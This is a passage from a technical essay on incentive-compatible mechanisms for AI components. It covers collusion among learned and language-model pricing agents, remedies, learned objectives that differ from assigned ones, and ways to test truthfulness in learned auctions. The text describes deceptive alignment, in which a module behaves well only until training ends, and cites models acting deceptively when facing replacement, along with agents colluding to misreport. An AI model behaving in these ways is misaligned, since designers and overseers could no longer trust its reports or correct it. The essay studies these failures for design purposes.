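| Five patient agents | 3% |

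Differences in goals, information and type of algorithm weakened collusion, while a difference in model size did not. The larger model led with a high price and the smaller one followed.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, placed inexpensive models from four companies in markets with four sellers. Lee tested 11 combinations, from four copies of one model to one of each, with 20 runs of 200 rounds per combination. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought, four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72%, and four DeepSeek agents captured 24%. Four copies of GPT-5 nano captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

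Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average. Only the markets with one seller of each kind were significantly less collusive than the average market where all sellers used the same model. Four sellers were also not always enough to keep prices down, although Keppo and colleagues' table might suggest that they are.

High prices did not always benefit the agents that set them. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini started with the highest prices and earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which undercut it slightly. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages, but often made less profit when they did. Some of this behavior may come from tendencies in the pretrained models rather than skill at maximizing profit.

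None of these experiments used a truthful mechanism or trained the models on the profits they earned. They are good evidence that several language models can coordinate without being asked to when a system describes payoffs to them. They don't show whether training on those payoffs would strengthen or remove the coordination.

### Collusion without intent

Competition law usually requires an agreement, and these agents never made one. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition from Abada, Harrington and others, under which algorithmic collusion occurs when learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without humans designing them to. Calvano and colleagues also require the algorithms to use a strategy of rewards and punishments. Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price bidders meet the broad definition but not the strict one, since they have no memory of what a rival did. Neither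 definition requires the algorithms to intend anything.

A designer of a modular system cares more about misreports than about prices, so it is reasonable to say that components collude when their joint misreports raise their combined payoff above what truthful reports would earn, and each misreport would cause a loss without the others. The joint overstatement of B qualifies, because either module would lose money by overstating alone. Two modules that overvalue B because they learned from the same faulty data would not qualify if their errors earned them nothing.

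This definition leaves open why components misreport. Kolumbus and colleagues describe the low bids of losing no-regret learners in second-price auctions as a degree of tacit collusion. These bids raise the winner's payoff, but they persist only because training fails to remove them. If the loser is paid to bid zero, however, it has a de facto incentive to misreport. The difference matters in practice because a little added variation may correct a misreport that training has merely failed to remove, but not one that training keeps rewarding.

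### Shared rewards and shared parameters

Modules of one system often have more in common than competing firms do. Suppose developers train modules 2 and 3 on the sum of their payoffs, perhaps because they belong to the same team. If module 2 alone reports 11, it loses 3 and module 3 gains 4, so the team earns 1 instead of nothing. If module 3 then also reports 11, the team earns 7. Training on the shared reward can therefore reach the joint overstatement one module at a time, whereas training on separate payoffs penalizes whichever module overstates first.

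If all three modules pool their payoffs instead, their total is highest when the best option wins and nobody pays a charge. Modules 2 and 3 can bring this about by reporting zero. Module 1 then gets A free, and the total rises from 3 to 10. The system still chooses correctly, but the modules' reports no longer show what B is worth.

Shared parameters can make components' reports move together. Chang and colleagues gave each module a duplicate to create competition, and the duplicates usually shared a bidding network. Suppose two such copies value an item at 10 and both bid b in a second-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns (10 − b)/2 on average, so both would earn the most if their shared bid were zero.

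Whether training produces this outcome depends on how it assigns credit. If the copies draw their bids separately and each update uses only that copy's own payoff, training treats the other copy's bids as fixed. A copy then gains by outbidding the other whenever the price is below 10, which pushes the bids towards the true value. But if training keeps changes to the shared parameters that raise the copies' average payoff, both bids fall together and the copies form a bidding ring. Developers use this second method whenever they compare whole versions of a shared network by how much its copies earn.

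Copies of a language model may respond alike to the same prompt, even when their parameters stay frozen and they share no updates. Evidence on whether this promotes collusion is mixed. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that differences in algorithm and information help prevent collusion, but Lee found no general benefit from mixing models. Lee also reports that *Institutional AI* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that chose how much to produce.

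### Remedies

Telling agents not to collude is the easiest remedy, but it has produced inconsistent results. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. According to Lee, the prohibition in *Institutional AI* did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement system did. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) compared three measures using DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in Fish and colleagues' market. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages, which grew with the overcharge, brought prices close to that level. Adding a seller that set random prices had the strongest effect.

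The random seller worked in an ordinary market, but unpredictable reports can also help under a truthful mechanism. Suppose modules 2 and 3 have settled on reporting 11, and the designer replaces module 3's report with its true value of 4 in 1% of rounds. Module 2's overstatement now costs it 3 in those rounds and gains it nothing in the others, so truthful reporting earns it 0.03 more per round on average. This gives module 2 a small incentive to be truthful, where it had none before. If the two modules share their payoffs, however, they have an incentive to keep overstating, because a truthful report by module 2 would make module 3 pay for B and cost the pair almost 7 per round.

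Under a strictly incentive-compatible rule, the joint overstatement would no longer be an equilibrium, as long as the penalties outweigh anything the modules gain from shared rewards or payments. Designers can reduce those gains by scoring modules separately and blocking transfers.

Banchio and Skrzypacz found that more feedback ended collusion among bidders in their first-price auctions, but they warn that learners that remember past bids could use this feedback to monitor each other and take turns winning.

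Once collusion has formed, replacing one participant may not end it. In experiments with language-model agents, *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found that collusion begun under a reward continued after the reward stopped, even when the agents knew it had stopped. When one agent was replaced, its partner remained collusive. If the reward was still in place, collusion formed again around that partner, even with newcomers based on other models. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but partial memory often kept it going. For a trained module, the equivalent of wiping memory would be resetting its parameters, which hold what it has learned.

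A designer can also switch to core-selecting payment rules, which require the winners to pay enough that no group of losers would have offered more. In the example, modules 2 and 3 would together have to pay at least 10, the amount that module 1 reports for A. Since B is worth only 7 to them, they would lose at least 3 by overstating its value together. However, *Exploiting Weak Supermodularity for Coalition-Proof Mechanisms* (2018) notes that no mechanism can prevent all the sellers in a market from raising their prices together.

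This protection requires giving up DSIC. Ausubel and Milgrom give a theorem that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only mechanism that makes truth-telling dominant, always picks the best outcome, and neither charges nor pays losing bidders. Suppose modules 2 and 3 actually value B at 6 and 8. B should win, and the Clarke charges would be 2 and 4. A core-selecting rule has to collect another 4, and if it splits that amount equally, module 2 pays 4 in total. If module 2 reported 5 instead of 6, it would still get B and would pay only 3.5, so it has a reason to understate its value.

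## What changes when a component has goals of its own?

Q-learners and language models both raised prices in the pricing experiments, but payoffs affected them differently. A Q-learner used its profits to update its estimates, which changed its later prices. The language models had frozen parameters and raised prices after being prompted to maximize profit. A language model might also pursue a goal that neither its training score nor its prompt specifies. The requirements for an incentive-compatibility guarantee depend on which of these influences affects the component's behavior.

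### Payoffs during and after training

While a module is training, its payoff changes its parameters, even if its inputs contain no information about the payoff. Once training stops, the payoff no longer changes the parameters. For example, if the operators of a frozen bidding module start deducting 5 points from its score for each overbid, the module keeps overbidding because the deduction changes neither its parameters nor its inputs.

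If the module is a language model, the operators can describe the deduction in its prompt, but this makes its bids more truthful only if the model works out which bids would trigger the deduction and bids partly to avoid it. It might do so because the prompt tells it to maximize its score, because training left it with a goal that the score serves, or because it imitates how people respond to penalties. The agents that inflated their confidence after reading about the benefits of selection could have done so for any of these reasons. Promising a frozen model $100 for an honest answer likewise only adds a sentence to its prompt, unless the model has a goal that the money would help it achieve.

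A designer who relies on training needs to know the assigned payoff and how the updates use it. A designer who relies on how a frozen model responds to a payoff also needs to know what goals the model has, and the assigned payoff may not be a reliable indication of those goals.

### When the learned objective differs from the assigned one

Evan Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* considers trained networks that are themselves optimizers, meaning that they search possible outputs for one that does well by an internal objective. The training program uses a base objective to adjust the network's parameters. For a bidding module, this is its assigned payoff. A learned objective, called the mesa-objective, guides the network's own search. Training compares only behavior, so it can't distinguish between two learned objectives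 that lead to equally good behavior on the training data.

Suppose developers train a module in second-price auctions and score it on its net payoff. In training, each item is worth 0.8 to the module, and the highest rival bid is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A module that pursues profit would bid 0.8, while one that pursues winning would bid 1, the highest bid allowed. Either would win every auction at an average price of 0.25. The developers then freeze the module and use it for items worth 0.4, against rival bids spread evenly between 0 and 1.

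| Learned objective | Bid in training | Average score in training | Bid in use | Average score in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Winning | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | −0.10 |

Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy under the assigned payoff in both settings, but the second module has no reason to bid truthfully in either.

More generally, suppose the module's learned objective counts a win as worth g and each unit of payment as a loss of λ. Winning at price p is then worth g − λp, which is positive whenever p is below g/λ. By the usual argument for the second-price auction, the module's dominant strategy is to bid

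g/λ.

The bid equals the true value v if g = v and λ = 1. A module that counts payments at half their size bids 2v, and one that attaches an extra benefit k to winning bids v + k. The auction still elicits a truthful report of the learned objective, but the designer wanted a report of v.

A designer who knew k could restore truthful bidding by charging the winner an extra k. Nothing similar works for a module that pursues only winning. Its preferences are the same whether the item is worth 0.2 or 0.9, and any report that is best for it in one case is also best in the other, so no mechanism can give it a strict incentive to reveal the item's value.

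More varied training would help, because the module that always bids 1 would lose points on items worth 0.4. But Hubinger and colleagues also describe a case, which they call deceptive alignment, in which good behavior throughout training would be misleading. A network might have a goal that extends beyond the current training step, understand that training will change it if it scores badly, and expect training to end. It could then serve its goal by scoring well until training ends. Such a module would respond to the assigned payoff by bidding truthfully, but only because a low score would change its parameters, and it would no longer have that reason once the developers froze them.

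### Do language models have stable preferences?

A mechanism can appeal to a language model's own goals only if the model has reasonably stable ones. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly showed each model two of these and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then fitted a utility with mean μ and variance σ² to each outcome, so that the probability of preferring x to y is

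Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

This utility model fitted the choices of larger language models better than those of smaller ones. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a language model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in a quarter of sets of three options, but the largest models had cycles in fewer than 1%. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

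Critics reply that the utilities depend heavily on how the question is worded. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Its preferences between nationalities became much weaker when critics reworded the question. Letting models reason before answering also brings such exchange rates much closer to one for one. This sensitivity matters for any mechanism that adds up reported values, since a tenfold change in one participant's values can easily change the outcome.

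The one-letter format also makes a utility easy to find. A language model assigns a number, called a logit, to each possible next token, and picks a token with probability proportional to e raised to its logit. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that economists use the same formula for choices based on noisy utilities. Utilities can therefore describe any single forced choice, and the test is whether the same utilities predict choices from other menus. In that paper's experiments on investment portfolios, models rarely produced preference cycles, but their choices were sensitive to the position of the options and to what else was on the menu. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of each pair, which gives a cleaner estimate, but a model in an auction gets its options in only one order.

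Even a stable preference may have little effect on what a model does. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to improve their task performance and found no reliable effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) argues that researchers should test the link between utilities and behavior rather than assume it. The paper also describes related work in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. These results are a reason not to rely on incentives that offer a frozen model outcomes it says it prefers.

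Estimating preferences from decisions avoids relying on a model's stated preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then calculate which costs would best explain the decision.

The kind of preference matters as well as its stability. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that every model tested was risk-averse in economic settings, though to different degrees. Risk aversion doesn't change the best bid in a second-price auction, because bidding truthfully does at least as well as any other bid, whatever rivals bid. But it distorts reports under a proper scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and its dislike of a Brier penalty grows with the square of the penalty. Its best report is then about 57%, which reduces the largest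 penalty it could receive.

### Does VCG fail when preferences depend on the prompt?

If a model's preferences change with its prompt, it may be unclear what a truthful report would be. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, presents a theorem that the VCG mechanism fails for such agents. It states that for any payment scheme, some assignment of prompts makes truthful reporting no longer a dominant strategy for at least one agent. The proof has four steps:

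1. Take an agent that prefers outcome A to B under prompt 1, and B to A under prompt 2.
2. Choose the other agents' values so that the mechanism picks A if this agent reports its values under prompt 1, and B if it reports its values under prompt 2.
3. Give the agent prompt 1, but let it report its values under prompt 2.
4. Calculate its payoff from both reports using its values under prompt 1, and show that the false report can earn more.

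The last step relies on a payment with the wrong sign. The Clarke charge is the others' best possible total minus their total under the chosen outcome. Guo's formula reverses this subtraction but still deducts the result from the agent's payoff, so the agent earns more by harming the others.

For example, suppose the agent values A at 3 and B at 0 under prompt 1, and A at 0 and B at 10 under prompt 2. The others together value A at 5 and B at 0.

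| Report by the agent under prompt 1 | Outcome | Payoff with the Clarke charge | Payoff with Guo's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values under prompt 1 (truthful) | A | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Values under prompt 2 (false) | B | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With the correct sign, the false report loses 8, and by the usual proof for Groves payments no false report can gain.

The proof also doesn't depend on changing preferences. It scores the agent by its values under prompt 1 throughout and uses prompt 2 only to supply a false report, which a person with fixed preferences could also send. If the argument worked, it would refute VCG for people too. VCG therefore remains truthful for an agent whose prompt stays the same from the report to the evaluation of the outcome.

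An agent's type can be undefined if its values depend on its prompt. Suppose the agent reports under prompt 2, and its operators then switch it to prompt 1. The mechanism picks B and charges the agent 5. The report was truthful and earned the agent 5 according to its values under prompt 2, but was false and lost it 5 according to its values under prompt 1. The VCG theorem assumes that the agent has one fixed type, so it doesn't specify which prompt's values to use.

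Someone outside the mechanism has to decide which preferences count as the model's type. If the model bids for an owner, the type is the owner's preferences, and in a single VCG decision the owner does best with a prompt that makes the model report them accurately. Guo's example of an institution that gives its model a lenient prompt for regulators and a strict one for auditors fits this case, because the preferences behind both prompts are the institution's. If there is no owner, the designer can fix the prompt or assign the model a payoff.

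Guo's own measurements suggest that preference reversals are a smaller practical problem than failures to choose the best move. In 500 instances of strategic games, changing the prompt reversed four models' preferences in 1.5% to 3.1% of cases. The models failed to choose the best move in 11% to 19% of cases, even though finding it required looking only two steps ahead.

The thesis recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms. In these, whenever a participant could first depart from the truthful strategy, the worst result of continuing with it is at least as good as the best result of departing. In an auction with a rising price, for example, a bidder who stays in while the price is below its value can do no worse than zero, and one who leaves gets exactly zero. Such a mechanism can make reasoning errors less likely, but the bidder still needs a defined value to compare with the price.

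### How language models bid in truthful auctions

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of undefined types by assigning each model a value. Three copies of a model, prompted to maximize expected profit, bid in each auction, with values drawn evenly from 0 to 49. The table gives the average distance from the theoretically best bid, as a percentage of the average best bid. The researchers reconstructed the figures for people from published experiments.

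| Bidder | Error in second-price auctions | Error in first-price auctions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The first-price results help interpret the second-price ones. A model could bid truthfully in a second-price auction by repeating the value in its prompt, without using the rules, but it would then bid too much in a first-price auction. GPT-5-mini, the only model in the group that reasons at length before answering, was almost exactly right in both, so it was responding to the incentives that the prompt described.

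People who misreport in second-price auctions usually bid too much, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini usually bid too little. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found a likely reason in the short plans the models wrote before bidding. The most common plan in second-price auctions was to bid slightly below the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66% of its first-price plans and 68% of its second-price plans. When a plan named an amount, the actual bid almost always matched it. These misreports look like a first-price strategy used in the wrong auction rather than the pursuit of a hidden goal.

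If so, a better explanation of the rules should help. Zhu and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B by changing the prompt while keeping the payoffs the same. The average error under the standard description was about $3.20.

| Addition to the prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| The bid determines whether you win, not what you pay | $1.95 |
| An outline of what happens if you win or lose | $1.29 |
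| A request to consider what the others will bid | $3.93 |
| An instruction to act as a risk-averse person | $4.71 |

None of these additions changes the best bid. The last result is especially informative because even a risk-averse bidder who understood the auction would bid its value. Replacing the sealed bid with a rising price also reduced errors. Gemma's average underbid fell from $5.30 to $0.30, and GPT-4o's fell from $3.30 to $0.50.

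In experiments by Shah and colleagues, describing a sealed bid as the price at which the bidder would leave a rising auction had mixed effects. The share of bids within 2% of the true value rose from 28% to 45% for GPT-4o but fell from 62% to 37% for Gemini and from 28% to 7% for Claude.

More capable models could also fail. With the standard rules, the average error across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash was only $0.03. Zhu and colleagues then described the same auction in terms of a "price to win" set by the other bids. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid truthfully, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In its plans, it often correctly derived the equilibrium strategy for a first-price auction, which with three bidders is to bid two thirds of the value. Values averaged $24.50, so this strategy would produce an average error of about $8.20. The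 rules and the model's reasoning ability were both adequate, but the guarantee still failed because the model misidentified the auction.

Such failures don't always change the outcome. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a second-price auction among three agents 30 times with each of two models. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was truthful in all 30 trials, and Llama 3.1 8B's in only one. But the agent with the highest value won every time with both models, so checking only who won would have shown no difference. Llama 4 Scout's perfect score is still limited evidence of truthfulness, because its winning bid was exactly 90 every time and the trials therefore tested the winner at only one value. There was also no first-price auction for comparison, so the model might have bid 90 under any rule.

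The same study included a negotiation without a truthful mechanism. Two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 of good B. One valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Their combined value would be 400 if each took the good it valued more, but 300, or 75% of the maximum, if they split both goods equally. In free conversation, successful negotiations achieved about 75% of the maximum with the smaller model and 76% with the larger one. A fixed format for offers raised the larger model's result to about 83% but barely raised the smaller one's. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training models to be agreeable may lead them to concede too early, in which case a habit from training can outweigh the payoff in the prompt.

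### Multi-agent systems as principal-agent problems

In economics, a "principal" delegates work and an "agent" carries it out. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that principal-agent theory fits systems in which a supervising language model assigns tasks to others. Two problems arise when the agent's goals differ from the principal's. With hidden information, the agent knows something relevant that the principal doesn't, such as its own ability, and can misrepresent it. With hidden action, the principal sees the result but not how carefully the agent worked.

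Their main example is a worker in a gold mine. Hard work raises the chance of a good result from one third to two thirds, and a good result is worth $2,000 to the owner instead of $500. The owner can't observe effort, so under a fixed wage the worker does as little as possible. If the owner pays a bonus for good results, working hard raises the worker's expected pay by a third of the bonus, and the worker will do it if that makes up for the extra effort. With a bonus of $100, the owner's expected profit rises from $1,000 to about $1,433.

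Language-model systems do have hidden information. A supervisor may not see everything its subordinates have read or the reasoning behind their answers, and a model's behavior is hard to predict from its parameters. But Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that this is harmless if the agents' goals match the principal's. Their evidence that goals can diverge comes largely from simulations in which models behaved deceptively when faced with replacement or a conflict between goals. These experiments show that models can act against their operators' wishes, which is a reason for precautions, but they don't show that subordinates in ordinary systems have stable goals on which a contract could base incentives.

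The bonus in the mining example also works only because the worker wants money. For a frozen model, the designer would need an equally effective incentive, and the weak link between models' preferences and their task performance suggests that finding one will be difficult. Unlike an employer, however, the designer can record everything a subordinate model reads and writes, give copies of it the same task and compare their answers, or change its parameters directly. Some information therefore stays hidden only because the designer chooses not to collect it, although checking all of it may take too many resources.

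The theory of hidden action is more widely useful during training than afterward, because during training it doesn't require the agent to want anything. Suppose a module can run a check that raises its chance of success from one third to two thirds, and training deducts 0.1 from its score for the computing time. With a reward of 1 for success, the check raises the average score by about 0.23, so training favors it. With a reward of 0.2, the check lowers the average score by about 0.03, so training teaches the module to skip it. Raising the reward during further training can restore the check. Once the parameters are frozen, offering the larger reward can't restore it unless the module can learn of the offer and pursues a goal that the reward would serve.

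## How can truthfulness be tested when the bidders or the rules are learned?

A designer who runs a second-price auction can rely on Vickrey's proof that no bidder gains by misreporting. If a neural network sets the outcome and the payments, there is usually no such proof, and the designer has to measure how much a participant could gain by misreporting. Even an exact measurement describes only the rules, and a learned bidder may still misreport under them, so the designer has to test the bidder separately.

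### Measuring the gain from a misreport

The usual measure is the regret from truthful reporting introduced earlier. For a participant of type t, when the others report s, it is

regret = max over r of u(r; t, s) − u(t; t, s).

This compares reports within a single auction, whereas a no-regret learner's regret compares bids over a whole series.

Dütting and colleagues built RegretNet, which learns auction rules that raise as much revenue as possible while keeping this regret low. Its two networks both take all the bids as input. For each item, the allocation network outputs each bidder's probability of getting it and the probability that it stays unsold. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the reported value of what they receive. A truthful bidder therefore never pays more than the expected value of their items.

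Training alternates between two steps:

1. With the networks frozen, the program takes a batch of sampled values and looks for a profitable misreport for each bidder. It starts from a trial misreport and makes 25 small changes, each in the direction that raises the bidder's payoff.
2. It then updates the networks to lower a loss, which for a single bidder is −revenue + λ × regret + (ρ/2) × regret². The regret here is the gain from the trial misreport.

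As long as some regret remains, the program keeps raising λ, so the penalty eventually outweighs any extra revenue from untruthful rules.

With one bidder and two items, each worth between 0 and 1, RegretNet's learned auction earned 0.554 on average, and its measured regret was below 0.001. The best truthful auction earns 0.550, so RegretNet could earn more only because it wasn't quite truthful. With two bidders and two items, where the best truthful auction was unknown, RegretNet earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best earlier computer-designed auction in the comparison.

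No bidder learned anything in these experiments. The program entered the sampled values as truthful bids and searched for misreports on the bidders' behalf.

### Why a search can miss misreports

A search gives only a lower bound on regret because it may miss a better misreport. Large auctions have too many possible misreports to try them all. With ten items and 1,000 possible bids on each, one bidder has 10^30 possible reports. Researchers therefore use gradient ascent from a limited number of starting points, but it can stop at a local maximum, run out of steps, or overshoot.

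*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a better search for misreports. The search first finds the best misreport for each item while keeping the bids on the other items truthful. It then uses these misreports, alone and combined, as starting points for gradient ascent. The table shows the results for three learned auctions with three bidders and ten items.

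| Learned auction | Regret with its original search | Regret with the guided search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

When retested, RegretNet's regret was still low, but RegretFormer's was about 70 times the original figure, so RegretFormer's higher revenue is poor evidence that it is a better truthful auction. In ALGnet, a bidder could gain 0.0022 by changing the bid on one item, more than the original search had found across all ten.

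The size of a search's steps strongly affected the regret it found. RegretFormer's original search used one starting point and large steps. A search with 1,000 starting points and equally large steps found a regret of 0.011, while one with 300 starting points and steps a hundredth of the size found 0.144.

Researchers still often measure regret instead of proving truthfulness. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) reports that relative regret stayed below 4% and treats this as confirmation of near incentive compatibility. In that test, one advertiser tried bids at intervals of 0.05 while the other's bid stayed at 0.3. This is good evidence about the tested cases, but it doesn't show how much an advertiser could gain by misreporting against a different bid.

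The designer can also look inside the network for the source of the regret. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, separated the activations of a trained auction network into 512 features and identified 165 that steadily shifted outcomes such as revenue when amplified. After each change, they searched again for the best misreports. Amplifying 26 of these features significantly raised the measured regret, and amplifying 17 lowered it. Doubling one feature added 0.033 to the measured regret. Any gain the search finds comes from a real misreport, but measured regret could fall simply because the search did worse on the altered network.

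### Certificates and estimates from samples

*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) replaces the search for profitable misreports with a proof. It uses networks built entirely from piecewise-linear functions. A solver can represent such a network exactly, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each unit is active, and find a bidder's most profitable misreport. This certifies that, for one particular set of values, the bidder can't gain more than a stated amount by misreporting.

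On average, gradient search found only about 60% to 80% of the certified regret. In auctions of two items between two bidders, the average certified regret was between 0.011 and 0.017, but a few sets of values had a regret of about 0.1. Each certificate covers only one set of values, so a designer who certifies a sample can still miss these rare cases. The method also slows down as items are added. With two bidders and three items, each certificate took almost three minutes.

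For a single item, a solver can check all possible bids. A deterministic auction is truthful if raising a winning bid never loses the item and the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, train a very small network to choose the winner, then use a solver to search for any case in which raising a winning bid would lose the item. If there is none, the auction is exactly truthful when payments are set by this rule. If the solver finds one, they can train the network on it or raise the winner's price enough to remove the problem.

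Exact truthfulness cost little revenue. In their main comparison, the verified auctions earned on average only 0.26% less than an upper limit that may be out of reach for any truthful auction. A version of RegretNet repaired with the same techniques earned 2.7% less than that limit. But the method needs small networks, and the researchers have extended it only to auctions of several identical units in which each bidder wants one.

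Another approach, for mechanisms that aren't truthful, is to estimate how much a participant could gain by misreporting. In *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) start from a sample of the other participants' types. For each pair of a true type and a false report on a grid, they average the gain from the false report over the sample, then take the largest average. They prove that, with high probability, no participant of any type can gain more on average than this estimate plus an error term. In a single-item first-price auction, the error falls roughly as one over the square root of the sample size.

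The grid has to be fine enough to detect sudden jumps in the payoff. Suppose a bidder in a first-price auction values the item at 1, and the highest rival bid is always between 0.775 and 0.85. Bidding just above 0.85 earns almost 0.15, while the truthful bid earns nothing. A grid of bids at multiples of 0.25 would show no gain, because a bid of 0.75 always loses. The proof therefore requires the jumps to be spread out. Balcan and colleagues show that this holds for several common auctions under mild assumptions.

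Their guarantee is weaker than approximate DSIC because it covers only the average gain from misreporting when the others report truthfully. No sample of types can reveal the worst case over all possible reports. If other modules may misreport, a designer could sample their actual reports instead, but would have to repeat the estimate whenever those modules changed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes a related weakness: auctions trained with regret penalties can stop being nearly truthful when values no longer follow the training distribution.

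### Rules that are truthful by construction

Designers can avoid these measurements by building truthfulness into the network. *BundleFlow* (2025), which learns auctions that sell combinations of items to a single bidder, relies on a result Peter Hammond proved in 1979. An auction is truthful if and only if it is equivalent to offering each bidder a menu of outcomes and prices that doesn't depend on their own bid, then giving them the best option according to that bid. In a second-price auction, for example, the two options on each bidder's menu are to get nothing and pay nothing, or to get the item and pay the highest rival bid.

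A network can learn such menus freely as long as its input leaves out the bidder's own report. *MenuNet* (2026) applies this to assigning students to schools. The network computes each student's menu from the other students' preferences, so a student can't improve their menu by lying.

In auctions with several bidders, two may choose the same item from their separate menus. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) penalizes such clashes during training. After training, a solver adjusts the prices to remove any that remain, and the final auction is exactly truthful.

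Long menus are another difficulty. If a buyer may want any combination of ten goods, the menu can need 1,024 options. *Learning Truthful Mechanisms without Discretization* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with a learned function that sets a price for every outcome. In an example with ten goods, the function earned more than 98% of the best possible revenue, compared with 81.1% for a learned list. The paper assumes that the seller has enough of each good for everyone, so buyers don't compete for the same goods.

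These designs guarantee truthfulness only for fixed rules. Balcan and colleagues point out that even the VCG mechanism generally stops being truthful when the organizer uses bids from one auction to set the terms of later ones. The same problem arises if engineers keep retraining an auction network on the bids it receives. A module's own report may then affect the menus it is offered later, even though it never affects its current one.

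### Small regret, large misreports

Payoffs are nearly flat around the best report, so a misreport can be much larger than the gain it brings. Regret close to zero therefore doesn't guarantee that participants will report almost truthfully.

Suppose a learned auction works like a second-price auction, except that it mistakenly refunds a tenth of every bid, whether or not the bidder wins. A module values the item at 0.6, and the highest rival bid is uniform between 0 and 1. If the module bids b, its expected payoff is

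0.6b − b²/2 + 0.1b.

The truthful bid earns 0.240, and the best bid, 0.7, earns 0.245. The regret is only 0.005, but training would lead the module to bid 0.1 above its value.

In this example, regret is half the square of the misreport, which follows from the slope of the payoff in a second-price auction. A regret of 0.001 still allows a misreport of about 0.045, and a designer who wants misreports below 0.01 needs a regret below 0.00005. This relationship also depends on the rivals' bids. If they were only a tenth as dense around the module's value, a regret of 0.005 would allow a misreport of about 0.32.

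In a learned auction with one bidder and two items, Curry and colleagues also found that the best misreports were often far from the true values, although no plotted case had a regret above 0.014. Curry, Fan and colleagues warn in *Automated Mechanism Design*, a survey of computer-designed mechanisms, that a small violation measured in payoff may cause a larger shift in bids. A designer who needs accurate reports should therefore measure how far the best misreport is from the true values, as well as the gain from it.

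For the same reason, the designer can learn little about a module's truthfulness from its payoff. A module can misreport noticeably and still earn a nearly perfect payoff, so the designer has to examine the reports themselves.

### Comparing reports with types

The most direct way to test a component is to compare its reports with a type that the designer has measured some other way. Chang and colleagues could do this because they knew the reward for each action in their simplest task. The MASK researchers compared language models' statements under pressure with beliefs elicited under neutral prompts.

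If a component's reports match its types across the whole range of types, it reports accurately in the tested situations, but the payoff may not be the reason. For example, a language model can bid truthfully by copying a value from its prompt. A mismatch larger than the measurement error shows that the component misreports, but not why.

The pattern of errors can narrow down the cause. With the mistaken refund, a well-trained module bids 0.1 too much at every value up to 0.9. A module that can make only one fixed bid overstates low values and understates high ones. A bidder that stopped learning because it always lost may bid almost anything below the winner's bid.

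Types measured from language models can be especially noisy. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, agents' confidence reports changed even when the second request was neutral. The designer should therefore measure each type more than once before treating a difference as a misreport.

### Retraining under a different payoff rule

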